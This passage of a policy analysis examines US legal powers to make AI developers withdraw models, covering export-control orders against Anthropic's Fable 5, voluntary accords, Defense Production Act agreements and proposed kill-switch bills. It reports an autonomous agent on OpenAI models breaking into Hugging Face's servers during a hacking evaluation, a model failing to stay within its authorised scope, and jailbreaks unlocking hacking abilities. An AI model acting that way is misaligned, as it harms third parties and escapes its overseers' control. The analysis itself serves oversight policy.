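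The developer also needs other companies to cooperate. The cloud companies that resell its model might switch it off even if the developer refused to, because they have large government contracts of their own and anyone who helps with an unlicensed export can be liable. The Commerce Department could also take away the developer's export privileges, which would put its overseas data centres at risk.

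A developer's future dealings with the government could be worth far more than 18 days of sales. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full blacklisting could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the Pentagon's actions. A developer that had defied one department could expect trouble from others, even if it eventually won its case.

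Obeying the order while suing avoids the risk of prison, but it may gain very little. Lin granted her preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. If the developer in this example filed on the first day and won just as quickly, it would get the model back one day early and save $10 million. A restraining order on the third day would save $150 million, but with only a 10% chance of getting one, the developer's expected gain would be $15 million. The developer would also be suing the same officials it needed to persuade that the model was safe.

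If the order lasted six months, however, it would cost the developer about $1.8 billion and give it a strong reason to sue. The government can avoid a lawsuit by lifting a legally doubtful order after a few weeks, once the developer has agreed to changes. The developer then has its model back and little reason to pay for a ruling, while a customer such as Legion has to explain why the case isn't moot. Without a ruling, the next developer to receive such a letter would know no more than Anthropic did in June about whether such a letter is lawful.

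## How legal doubt affects voluntary withdrawal

Officials can't be much surer than developers that a withdrawal order would be lawful, so they may prefer asking a developer to withdraw a model over issuing an order that a judge might strike down.

Even if the government can only ask a developer to withdraw a model, it can influence the decision in several ways. It may know things the developer doesn't. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in chemical and biological defence, and secure computing among the capabilities that no private company can replicate. Officials can also offer or withhold contracts, or hint that an order will follow. They can put a warning in writing, which would make it hard for the developer to claim ignorance if the model later hurt someone. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’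 task force will push AI* reports that legal experts doubt that product liability and anti-hacking laws fit AI models, so a written warning would worry developers less than it would if the law were clearer.

### What developers have agreed to

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 deals with models before their release and gives no instructions about models already on the market. Section 3(b), as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model, and choose those partners together with officials.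 An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Slaughter and May. The developer could still release the model after the 30 days even if testers found something alarming.

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing is narrow. Section 3(c) provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing requirement, though Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the order as explicitly barring mandatory licensing. Section 5(a) also preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, so the Commerce Department didn't break the order when, ten days later, it required licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export law. Even a broader disclaimer would have been little use to Anthropic in court, because under section 5(c) the order creates no enforceable rights.

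The White House accord of 29 September covers models in use as well as in training. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they hack anything they shouldn't;
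- a team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results.

The closest the accord comes to a duty to withdraw is its promise that the company will remediate any problems. Pulling a model would be one way to do that, but the company chooses the remedy and the accord sets no deadline. It appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Nothing the government has released gives its "super intelligence" task force a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

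The accord might still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that publicly promised an outside audit and never arranged one would be an obvious target. But none of the six companies promised to withdraw a model at the government's request, so the Commission would have no such promise to enforce.

Agreements for government testing don't give officials a veto either. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These let government testers examine major models before and after release and give the companies feedback. In June, Anthropic also promised faster warnings about jailbreaks, but it didn't promise to take a model down. When seven companies made earlier voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, Michigan Public (2023)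 noted that the government had no exact plan for holding them to account.

So none of these arrangements obliges a developer to pull a released model.

### A withdrawal plan agreed in advance

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4558) could support something more specific. It lets competing companies make agreements with one another for the sake of national defence, under government supervision, in five steps:

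1. The President, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or to preparations for it.
2. The official consults the Attorney General and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, then meets the companies under rules on public notice and record-keeping.
3. The companies write an agreement. They can add "plans of action", which set out how they will carry it out.
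4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General finds that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose.
5. The agreement takes effect for up to five years, and the government can extend it.

In return, the companies get a defence against antitrust claims. They also get a defence against breach-of-contract claims if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out the agreement during an emergency.

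Shipping companies already use section 708 to plan for emergencies. Under the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, they commit ships in advance, and the Defense Department can call up the ships in stages. The Federal Emergency Management Agency made a similar agreement on medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. It held a public meeting in May 2020, and the agreement took effect in August. That is far too slow for a newly discovered jailbreak, so AI developers would have to finish an agreement before they needed it.

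An agreement under section 708 could probably include a plan to withdraw models. Such an agreement must help provide for the national defence but does not have to raise output, so it avoids the main difficulty with an allocation order. For example, five developers might agree on what to do if government testers and an outside laboratory both confirm that a jailbreak yields working attacks on water utilities. Each developer would then have six hours to suspend any of its models that failed the same test, and the suspension could last up to three days.

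The antitrust defence matters most when several models are dangerous in the same way, as Anthropic claimed in June, because rivals that jointly stop selling a product risk an antitrust lawsuit. A developer that withdraws only its own model doesn't face that risk, but it might still want the contract defence. The Act's separate liability clause wouldn't help, because it covers only compliance with orders, and a telephone call asking for voluntary withdrawal isn't an order.

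A company could still back out of a voluntary agreement under section 708, because the section sets no penalty for doing so. But the companies and the government would already have agreed on who decides, on what evidence and for how long. Anthropic and the administration had to argue about these questions over the telephone. Section 708 also stays in force if the rest of the Act lapses in December. No AI developer appears to have made such an agreement.

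### When it pays to say yes

Without a plan, a developer has to decide on each request as it arrives. Leaving safety motives aside, it should comply if C < p × L, or equivalently if p > C/L, where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance of an effective order after a refusal, and L is the loss that order would bring.

The invented model from the earlier example earns $10 million a day, so switching it off for two days at officials' request would cost the developer $20 million. If the developer refuses, officials might issue an order that keeps the model offline for 18 days, at a cost of $180 million. The developer should therefore comply if it thinks the chance of an effective order is above 20/180, or about 11%.

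An order is effective if the developer obeys it, even if it is unlawful. Suppose there is a 50% chance that officials would issue an order, and the developer's lawyers are 70% sure that it would be unlawful. If the developer would obey anyway, p is still 50% and the expected loss is $90 million, so it should grant the request. The lawyers' opinion would matter if a judge were likely to suspend the order quickly. If there were a 90% chance that a judge would suspend it before it cost the developer anything, p would fall to 5% and the expected loss to $9 million, so the developer should refuse. But judges probably wouldn't act that fast on a national security order, so legal doubt affects the decision less than one might expect.

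A developer's own concern for safety makes it easier to comply, because withdrawing the model also achieves something the developer wants. Concern for its reputation can lead it to comply or to refuse. It would look terrible if it refused and criminals then used its model in an attack, but it might look unreliable, especially abroad, if it switched off its best model after one telephone call. Two days after the June order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against overreliance on particular models and told reporters that it is "never a good idea to have one option", Axios reported.

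| Request | Net cost of complying | Chance of an effective order above which complying pays |
|---|---|---|
| Two days offline | $20 million | 11% |
| Two days offline, and the developer values the harm avoided at $15 million | $5 million | 3% |
| Two days offline, and complying drives away $30 million of business | $50 million | 28% |
| Offline with no end date, probably for 18 days | $180 million | None |

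A developer that valued the harm avoided at more than $20 million would withdraw the model for two days without any threat. In the last row, complying costs as much as the order would, so a developer with no safety concerns has no reason to comply, even if an order is certain to follow a refusal. The rule also assumes that complying prevents an order. Slaughter and May warn that taking part in the government's voluntary framework is "clearly no guarantee against government intervention", and a developer that expected an order either way would have less reason to comply.

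### Does doubt make the government's threats stronger?

The clearest threat so far came from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who is also responsible for the task force's relations with AI companies. In a video interview with The Information, reported on 19 October, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He mentioned past limits on exporting encryption and limits on foreign nationals' use of a technology, and added that the executive branch had many other tools, including Justice Department enforcement.

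Michael's quoted words are milder than the headlines. He promised that the administration would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue", which is a narrower condition than a failure to cooperate. But he also held up Anthropic as an example, saying the company refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. Developers would understand this as a warning against refusing to withdraw a model.

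His encryption example helps the government less than he seems to think. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to the same limits, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

Legal doubt makes such a threat stronger than it would be if the law clearly denied the government this power, because in that case a developer could ignore Michael. The threat would be stronger still if the law clearly granted the power, though a clear law would probably also say when officials could use it. Doubt lets them threaten companies without accepting those limits. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the June order has become a standing tool against any lab that "becomes inconvenient", with no need to prove actual harm.

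There is some evidence that the June order influenced other companies. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reports that OpenAI limited the release of its most advanced model around that time, citing the White House's concerns about hacking. OpenAI may well have shared those concerns, but it had also just seen the government force a competitor's best model offline. That must have raised its estimate of p, whatever its lawyers thought of export law.

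### Does doubt let a developer refuse?

In June, Anthropic kept its models running during what one official called "begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The company disputes that description.

The decision rule can explain the refusal without legal doubt. The request apparently had no end date, so complying could have harmed Anthropic as much as an order would have. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor and officials hadn't given it the details, so it saw little safety benefit. It also feared the precedent because it believed the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It had little reason to expect an order, because the government had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that it refused because its lawyers thought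 the government lacked the power.

If Anthropic was relying on legal doubt, it helped for only a few hours. The company refused over the telephone, but then obeyed a letter whose legal basis was at least as doubtful.

Developers do grant requests that cost them less. Before the June order, Anthropic had cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. It lost one customer rather than the revenue from a whole model, so even a small chance of trouble would have justified complying.

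Other decisions to hold back a model don't seem to have involved a request. In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He called this "very substantial in a race" where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. In terms of the rule, both companies apparently valued safety enough to act without a threat.

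These cases are encouraging but weak evidence that a developer would withdraw a popular model because officials asked. Nobody had built a business on GPT-6.1 Astra, so shelving it was less disruptive than switching off a model with millions of users. Both companies also acted on their own judgement of the danger, whereas in June Anthropic disagreed with the government's. Outside pressure may also have influenced OpenAI, since the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly investigating the company over an earlier incident in which its agents hacked another company.

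Michael thinks companies should do more of this themselves. In the October interview, reported in Korean by SBS News in *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것*, he compares developers that call for regulation to drunk drivers who want someone else to stop the car. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a developer that stops alone loses customers to rivals that don't, so it can sincerely want a rule that stops everyone. Amodei now wants the government to have the power to halt development temporarily.

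### Does doubt cost time in an emergency?

In June, legal doubt caused a delay of a few hours at most. If officials had had an undisputed power to withdraw the model, they could perhaps have sent an order on Friday morning instead of that afternoon. But they might have telephoned first anyway, because a developer that agrees can act immediately and may help to fix the problem. The Commerce Department also didn't wait for anyone to settle whether access to a model is an export.

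A few hours could matter much more for an open-weight model. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights at noon, and officials learn at 9 a.m. that the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. If they spend three hours on persuasion and legal advice, they lose their only chance to stop publication.

Restoring the models took far longer than shutting them down, partly because the letter set no standard for lifting the controls. Uncertainty about what officials wanted therefore seems to have caused more delay than uncertainty about their powers. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* predicts that companies will also "slow-walk new models" because they can't tell what might trigger the next order. This seems plausible, but the article gives no measurements. The delay wouldn't be entirely bad if companies used the extra weeks for safety testing.

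### When a request becomes coercion

The Cato Institute objects that cooperation under these conditions may not be voluntary. It suggests that Michael's remarks could be jawboning, where officials use informal threats to get what they can't or don't want to order formally. If so, companies would be making agreements to avoid an undisclosed and potentially growing set of sanctions. Cato also complains that no agency is clearly responsible for judging whether companies keep their commitments, and that there is no threshold for deciding when they have failed.

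In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court distinguished persuasion from coercion. Officials may criticise, argue and ask, but they may not threaten adverse government action to punish or suppress speech. The NRA alleged that after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that the NRA could pursue its claim.

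Lower courts generally consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The Supreme Court treated the official's power as relevant but not decisive, so officials couldn't excuse a threat of export controls just by saying they might lack the power to impose them.

The June call looks coercive on Anthropic's account, because it set a 90-minute deadline and came from a government with obvious power over the company. The early calls look more like persuasion on the White House's account. Michael's interview did not target a particular company, so it would be harder to challenge on its own, but a developer could later use it to show what officials meant by a polite request.

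However, *Vullo* protects speech, and officials wanted to stop a model from helping hackers. Cato answers that the First Amendment protects many expressive ways of developing and using AI. That argument is strongest against the abuse Cato fears most, a President threatening export controls because a model is "too woke" or spreads what he considers disinformation. Officials would then be trying to suppress views they disliked, as Vullo allegedly was. A developer under pressure over working attack code would have a much weaker claim, however forcefully officials pressed it. So Cato could be right that some cooperation is coerced, even where a court would offer no remedy.

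Cato's objection is less persuasive for the September accord, because the government does not appear to have forced the companies to give anything up. They promised controls that most of them already had in some form, and Amodei had been publicly asking for closer oversight.

### The case for staying informal

Informal requests have advantages. Officials can ask a developer to block one customer, disable one feature or wait three days, and change the request as they learn more, whereas a statute written this year might define danger by abilities that every model has next year. Officials may also be able to show a few cleared employees classified evidence that they would hesitate to put before a court. Developers may report problems earlier if a report starts a conversation rather than a legal proceeding. The Pentagon's Emil Michael prefers enforcing existing laws to regulating products in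 advance, and suggests that companies could voluntarily pause some work while they study the risks, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

The weakness of this approach is that it relies on the developer's information and goodwill. Scott Kupor, another leader of the task force, seems to recognise the problem with relying on the developer's information. He says in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that the government won't just wait for companies to report that they have done their work, and he wants officials to be able to verify outside audits. But verification wouldn't settle what happens when a developer accepts the test result and still thinks the model should stay available. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing can't replace mandatory review, according to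 MeriTalk.

Officials could improve their requests without waiting for Congress by putting each one in writing, with the evidence, an end date and the test that the developer must pass to restore the model. On the invented figures above, limiting an open-ended request to two days would lower the developer's threshold from certainty to one in nine, a bigger change than most threats could achieve. A written request would also give a judge a record to examine if the developer later claimed that officials had coerced it.

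## Proposed laws that would create a shutdown power

Congress could remove most of this doubt by explicitly granting a shutdown power and setting conditions for its use. After the June order, the Institute for Law & AI argued that the government should address the risks of the most advanced models in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". Five proposals appeared in the second half of 2026, and they go further than two other bills: H.R. 7688, which would renew and narrow the Defense Production Act, and the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled items.

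### The five proposals

Two of the proposed laws are House bills from 23 July. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) is a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Most of it concerns safety plans, audits and incident reports. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* correctly reports that it would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model.

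Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill among lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Politico obtained a copy, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports the main terms. A company spokesperson said the draft represented the policy framework Anthropic published in June (The Business Times, *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). That framework proposed fines tied to a developer's global revenue (Quartz, 2026).

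Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to let the NSA review their models before release.

The fifth proposal comes from California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill-switch requirement two years ago, but in September he asked state agencies how to create one, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the report that followed on 16 November.

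| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | American AI Security Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, if the operator sells access and earned $500 million from them the year before | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "The most powerful models"; exact threshold not reported | "Covered foundation models", under rules from Commerce | Advanced models from major developers |
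| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Imminent risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage | Nearly the same figures, if the risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls | A planned release or a substantial modification | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing human control |
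| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | NSA, whose recommendations the developer must generally carry out | State officials |
| Notice and hearing | None before the order; 48 hours to ask for reconsideration | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time; a hearing on request | Commerce must go to court first; other details not reported | NSA review before release; no hearing reported | Order takes effect at once; challenge comes afterwards |
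| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Not reported | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Until the danger passes |
| Penalty for defiance | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day per violation, and up to 10 years in prison | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Court review | D.C. Circuit, if the company files within 60 days | Federal district court in Washington, once there is a final order | A judge decides at the start | Not reported | Developer can seek a temporary injunction |
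| Status in late November 2026 | In a House committee | In two House committees | Draft, circulated to lawmakers | In two House committees | Needs state legislation |

The American AI Security Act would create an NSA review before release, but no power to withdraw a model afterward. A model already on the market would go back to the NSA only if its developer substantially modified it. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without NSA approval.

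### What officials would have to prove

The two July bills differ in when the government could act. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS must first determine that an incident "has occurred", so it couldn't stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights that hadn't yet caused one. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could issue an order before the weights went online.

On the other hand, an AI agent that steals $150 million from a bank on its own initiative would clearly meet the first bill's conditions. It would meet the second bill's conditions only if Commerce found an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Congress could reasonably want both powers.

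The FRONTIER Act would also allow more of the five commands that "withdraw the model" can mean than H.R. 9917 would. Commerce could stop internal use, further training, and service to everyone or to particular groups. An order would bind cloud companies that knowingly help the developer break it, and would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models that the developer trains largely on the original model's answers. H.R. 9917 lists stopping the model, cutting off users and shutting the system down, but not stopping training. Neither bill lets officials order a developer to delete the model's weights, and H.R. 9917 requires the company to preserve them.

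### Order first, or ask a judge first?

H.R. 9917 is the simplest of the proposals that let an order take effect before it is reviewed. A company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, and DHS then has five days to answer. If DHS doesn't answer, the request fails. The order stays in force throughout this process. The bill sets no end date for the order and no test for lifting it.

A fine of $20 million a day is twice what the hypothetical model from earlier examples earns, so its developer would lose money by defying the order. A developer whose model earned $30 million a day could still make a profit, and H.R. 9917 has no prison terms. But DHS could ask the Attorney General to sue the company. If a judge ordered it to comply, further refusal would be contempt.

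The FRONTIER Act also lets the government issue an order before holding a hearing, though with much more procedure. The Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, Commerce must share the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. To keep the model offline after the provisional order lapses, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings.

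But this bill is harder on developers than H.R. 9917 in one respect, because no court may hear an ordinary challenge to a provisional order until a final order exists. A Secretary could keep a model offline for 45 days and let the order lapse without ever defending it before a judge, though he couldn't issue another one unless the facts were materially different. The bill lets courts hear claims that the shutdown power itself is unconstitutional, but it's unclear whether that includes a claim that a particular order punished a company for its speech.

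One reason to order a shutdown first is that officials may have only hours before a developer publishes weights or an agent reaches another company's computers. Another is that a developer whose hosted model is wrongly shut down loses money but can restore service the next day, whereas nobody can reverse 50 deaths. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Lieu says the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models.

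The case for requiring a judge's approval first draws on what happened in June, when the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, which no court appears to have tested. An official who needs a judge's signature has to write the evidence down. Approval could come quickly, because judges already grant search warrants and restraining orders within hours, sometimes after hearing only one side. A judge would also offer some protection against a President who claimed a safety emergency to punish a company he disliked.

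Caution makes judges slow to restore a suspended model. But if the government needed a judge's approval before suspending it, the same caution might lead an uncertain judge to leave it running. So whether the model is already suspended when a judge hears the case could matter more than the wording of the legal test.

A rough calculation can compare ordering a shutdown immediately with waiting for a judge. Let q be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm that would happen while officials waited, and W the harm from a wrongful shutdown that a judge would have refused. Ordering first is better if q × H > (1 − q) × W, or equivalently if q > W/(W + H).

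Suppose W is $180 million, the cost of taking the invented model offline for 18 days. If waiting for a judge would allow $1 billion in damage (H), officials should order the shutdown first when they think the danger is more than about 15% likely to be real. If waiting would allow $100 million in damage, the threshold rises to about 64%. A judge who could rule in three hours would make H much smaller in most cases, but not if the weights were due to be posted online in two hours. The calculation assumes that judges never make mistakes, which favors waiting, but it also leaves out what a wrongful shutdown costs customers, which favors ordering first.

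A sensible compromise would let officials order a shutdown that would lapse after perhaps three days unless a judge confirmed it. California's proposal comes closest to this. Its orders would take effect immediately, pending judicial review, and officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

Anthropic's draft would regulate Anthropic itself, and Commerce had forced the company's best models offline four months before the draft became public, so the company has an obvious interest in a high threshold and in putting a judge between itself and Commerce. Its argument may still be right, since the June events support it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called the June letter legally shaky, described the draft as "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill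 to US lawmakers*.

### Fable 5 under the two designs

H.R. 9917's sponsors cited the June action against Fable 5 when they introduced the bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. But the bill probably wouldn't have authorised that action, because Amazon's jailbreak doesn't seem to have caused a covered incident, and the bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. The bill treats a model's pursuit of a goal its developer never intended as a loss of control. DHS might argue that this covers a jailbroken model, although such a model is doing what its user asked.

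Read literally, the revenue test would also exclude every new model until the year after its release, because the operator must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Fable 5, for example, was three days old on 12 June, so it had earned nothing in 2025. A court might avoid this result by reading "such technology" to cover a company's large AI systems as a group, and DHS could also fix the definition by rule.

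Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could have issued a provisional order that evening if he had made a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The order could have covered Americans explicitly, rather than depending on Anthropic's inability to identify foreigners. He would have had to describe the danger, explain in writing why there was no time for notice, and state the criteria for lifting the order. If Anthropic had then applied to have it lifted, he would have had 14 days to answer. These rules might not have kept Fable 5 online on 12 June, but Anthropic's engineers would have known what they had to do to get the order lifted.

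The harder issue is whether the jailbreak posed a risk on that scale. Anthropic's main evidence was that other models, including Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The FRONTIER Act excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a general-purpose AI model, so Kimi K2.7 wouldn't count. For cyber weapons, however, the definition requires that the help be "not publicly available". Anthropic could still argue that the help didn't meet this requirement because anyone could get it from Kimi.

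Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge of a similar risk before the shutdown. It had evidence of ordinary exploit code and no written assessment, so it would probably have failed that Friday, and Fable 5 would have stayed online. Whether that would have been good depends on who was right about the jailbreak. If the jailbreak unlocked the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, as David Sacks claimed, criminals could have used them until officials assembled better proof.

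### The Hugging Face breach

In mid-July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model OpenAI had not yet released. According to Roll Call, OpenAI said the incident happened during an internal evaluation that measured the models' hacking abilities by prompting them "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths".

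Lieu and Moran introduced H.R. 9917 two days later, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it might not cover the breach, because the agent was taking part in a structured test, which the bill excludes. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and one of the models was unreleased.

DHS could reasonably respond to the first point that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". The attack may have started in the test, but the break-in was on Hugging Face's servers, which were not part of a controlled environment. OpenAI would reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and that the agent was still carrying out the evaluation.

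The bill requires DHS to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, so DHS could add unreleased models. But DHS has no such power over the definition of a covered incident, which contains the testing exclusion. Congress would have to change that definition, for example by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

The FRONTIER Act avoids both problems because it covers internal use and has no general exclusion for testing, but its threshold is much higher. Business Today notes that none of the year's AI security incidents caused catastrophic casualties or destruction worth billions of dollars. Commerce would have to find that OpenAI's continued use of the models created an imminent risk of something far worse, such as an attack on a power grid. An agent's earlier escape would support that finding but wouldn't prove it.

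A judge applying Anthropic's draft would have had much better evidence than in June. The breach had a victim, and the developer admitted that its models were responsible. The draft also lists a model evading its developer's controls as a danger. The parties would again argue about scale, and the judge might well refuse to treat one breach as proof of a billion-dollar threat.

California's wording fits these facts best because it includes a serious risk of losing human control. But the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. OpenAI said it was strengthening its protections, so the power might not have applied.

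These powers would have been of little use during the attack unless officials knew whose agent it was, so the reporting deadlines may matter as much as the shutdown power. H.R. 9917 would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident, in which time an agent can do a great deal. The FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours, and California's recommendations 48 hours.

### Would the older powers survive?

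H.R. 9917 has no clause about other statutes, so it would add a new power and leave the older ones in place. A developer that defeated a DHS order in the D.C. Circuit could still receive an is-informed letter from Commerce the same day. The developer could argue that Congress, by setting conditions on shutdowns, had implicitly ruled out shutdowns that don't meet those conditions. The steel seizure case gives that argument some support, but a court might conclude that Congress wanted the government to have several powers.

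The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the "exclusive means" by which federal officials, including the President, may restrict a frontier model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. No older statute could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to the new section, which would rule out using the Defense Production Act, IEEPA or export control law for that purpose. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so the Commerce Department couldn't avoid it by calling a shutdown a licence requirement. A developer could also sue to block an unauthorised order, which matters because export law otherwise bars most ordinary legal challenges.

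The exclusivity rule has a gap because it depends on the government's reason for acting. In June Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Commerce could give that reason again and deny that it was acting to prevent an imminent catastrophe. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. An official who claimed a smaller danger could thus keep using the older powers, which give the developer fewer safeguards. Congress could close the gap by making the new procedure exclusive for every shutdown based on what a model can do.

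Anthropic's draft would go further, at least in outline, by prohibiting any other federal department, agency or officer from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use. Its effect would depend largely on whether "halting" included a rule that cut off access only for foreigners, which was all the June order required on paper. The reported terms of the American AI Security Act include nothing that would displace older powers.

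Congress can override state laws, and the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Shutdown orders aren't on that list, and the exclusivity clause binds only federal officials. California could perhaps keep a shutdown power but lose the audits and reports it would use to decide when to order a shutdown. Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same three areas. In June, the company had opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

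Trahan now wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, according to a summary she released on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast reports that no bill text has followed. Lieu also wants a federal minimum, and he hopes to pass H.R. 9917 before this Congress ends on 3 January. The bill has at least 11 cosponsors, including two Republicans (PolicyRisk, 2026). If it fails, he can try again as a member of the leadership when Democrats control the House. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks. From 7 December, California's legislators can introduce a version of the state's recommendations.
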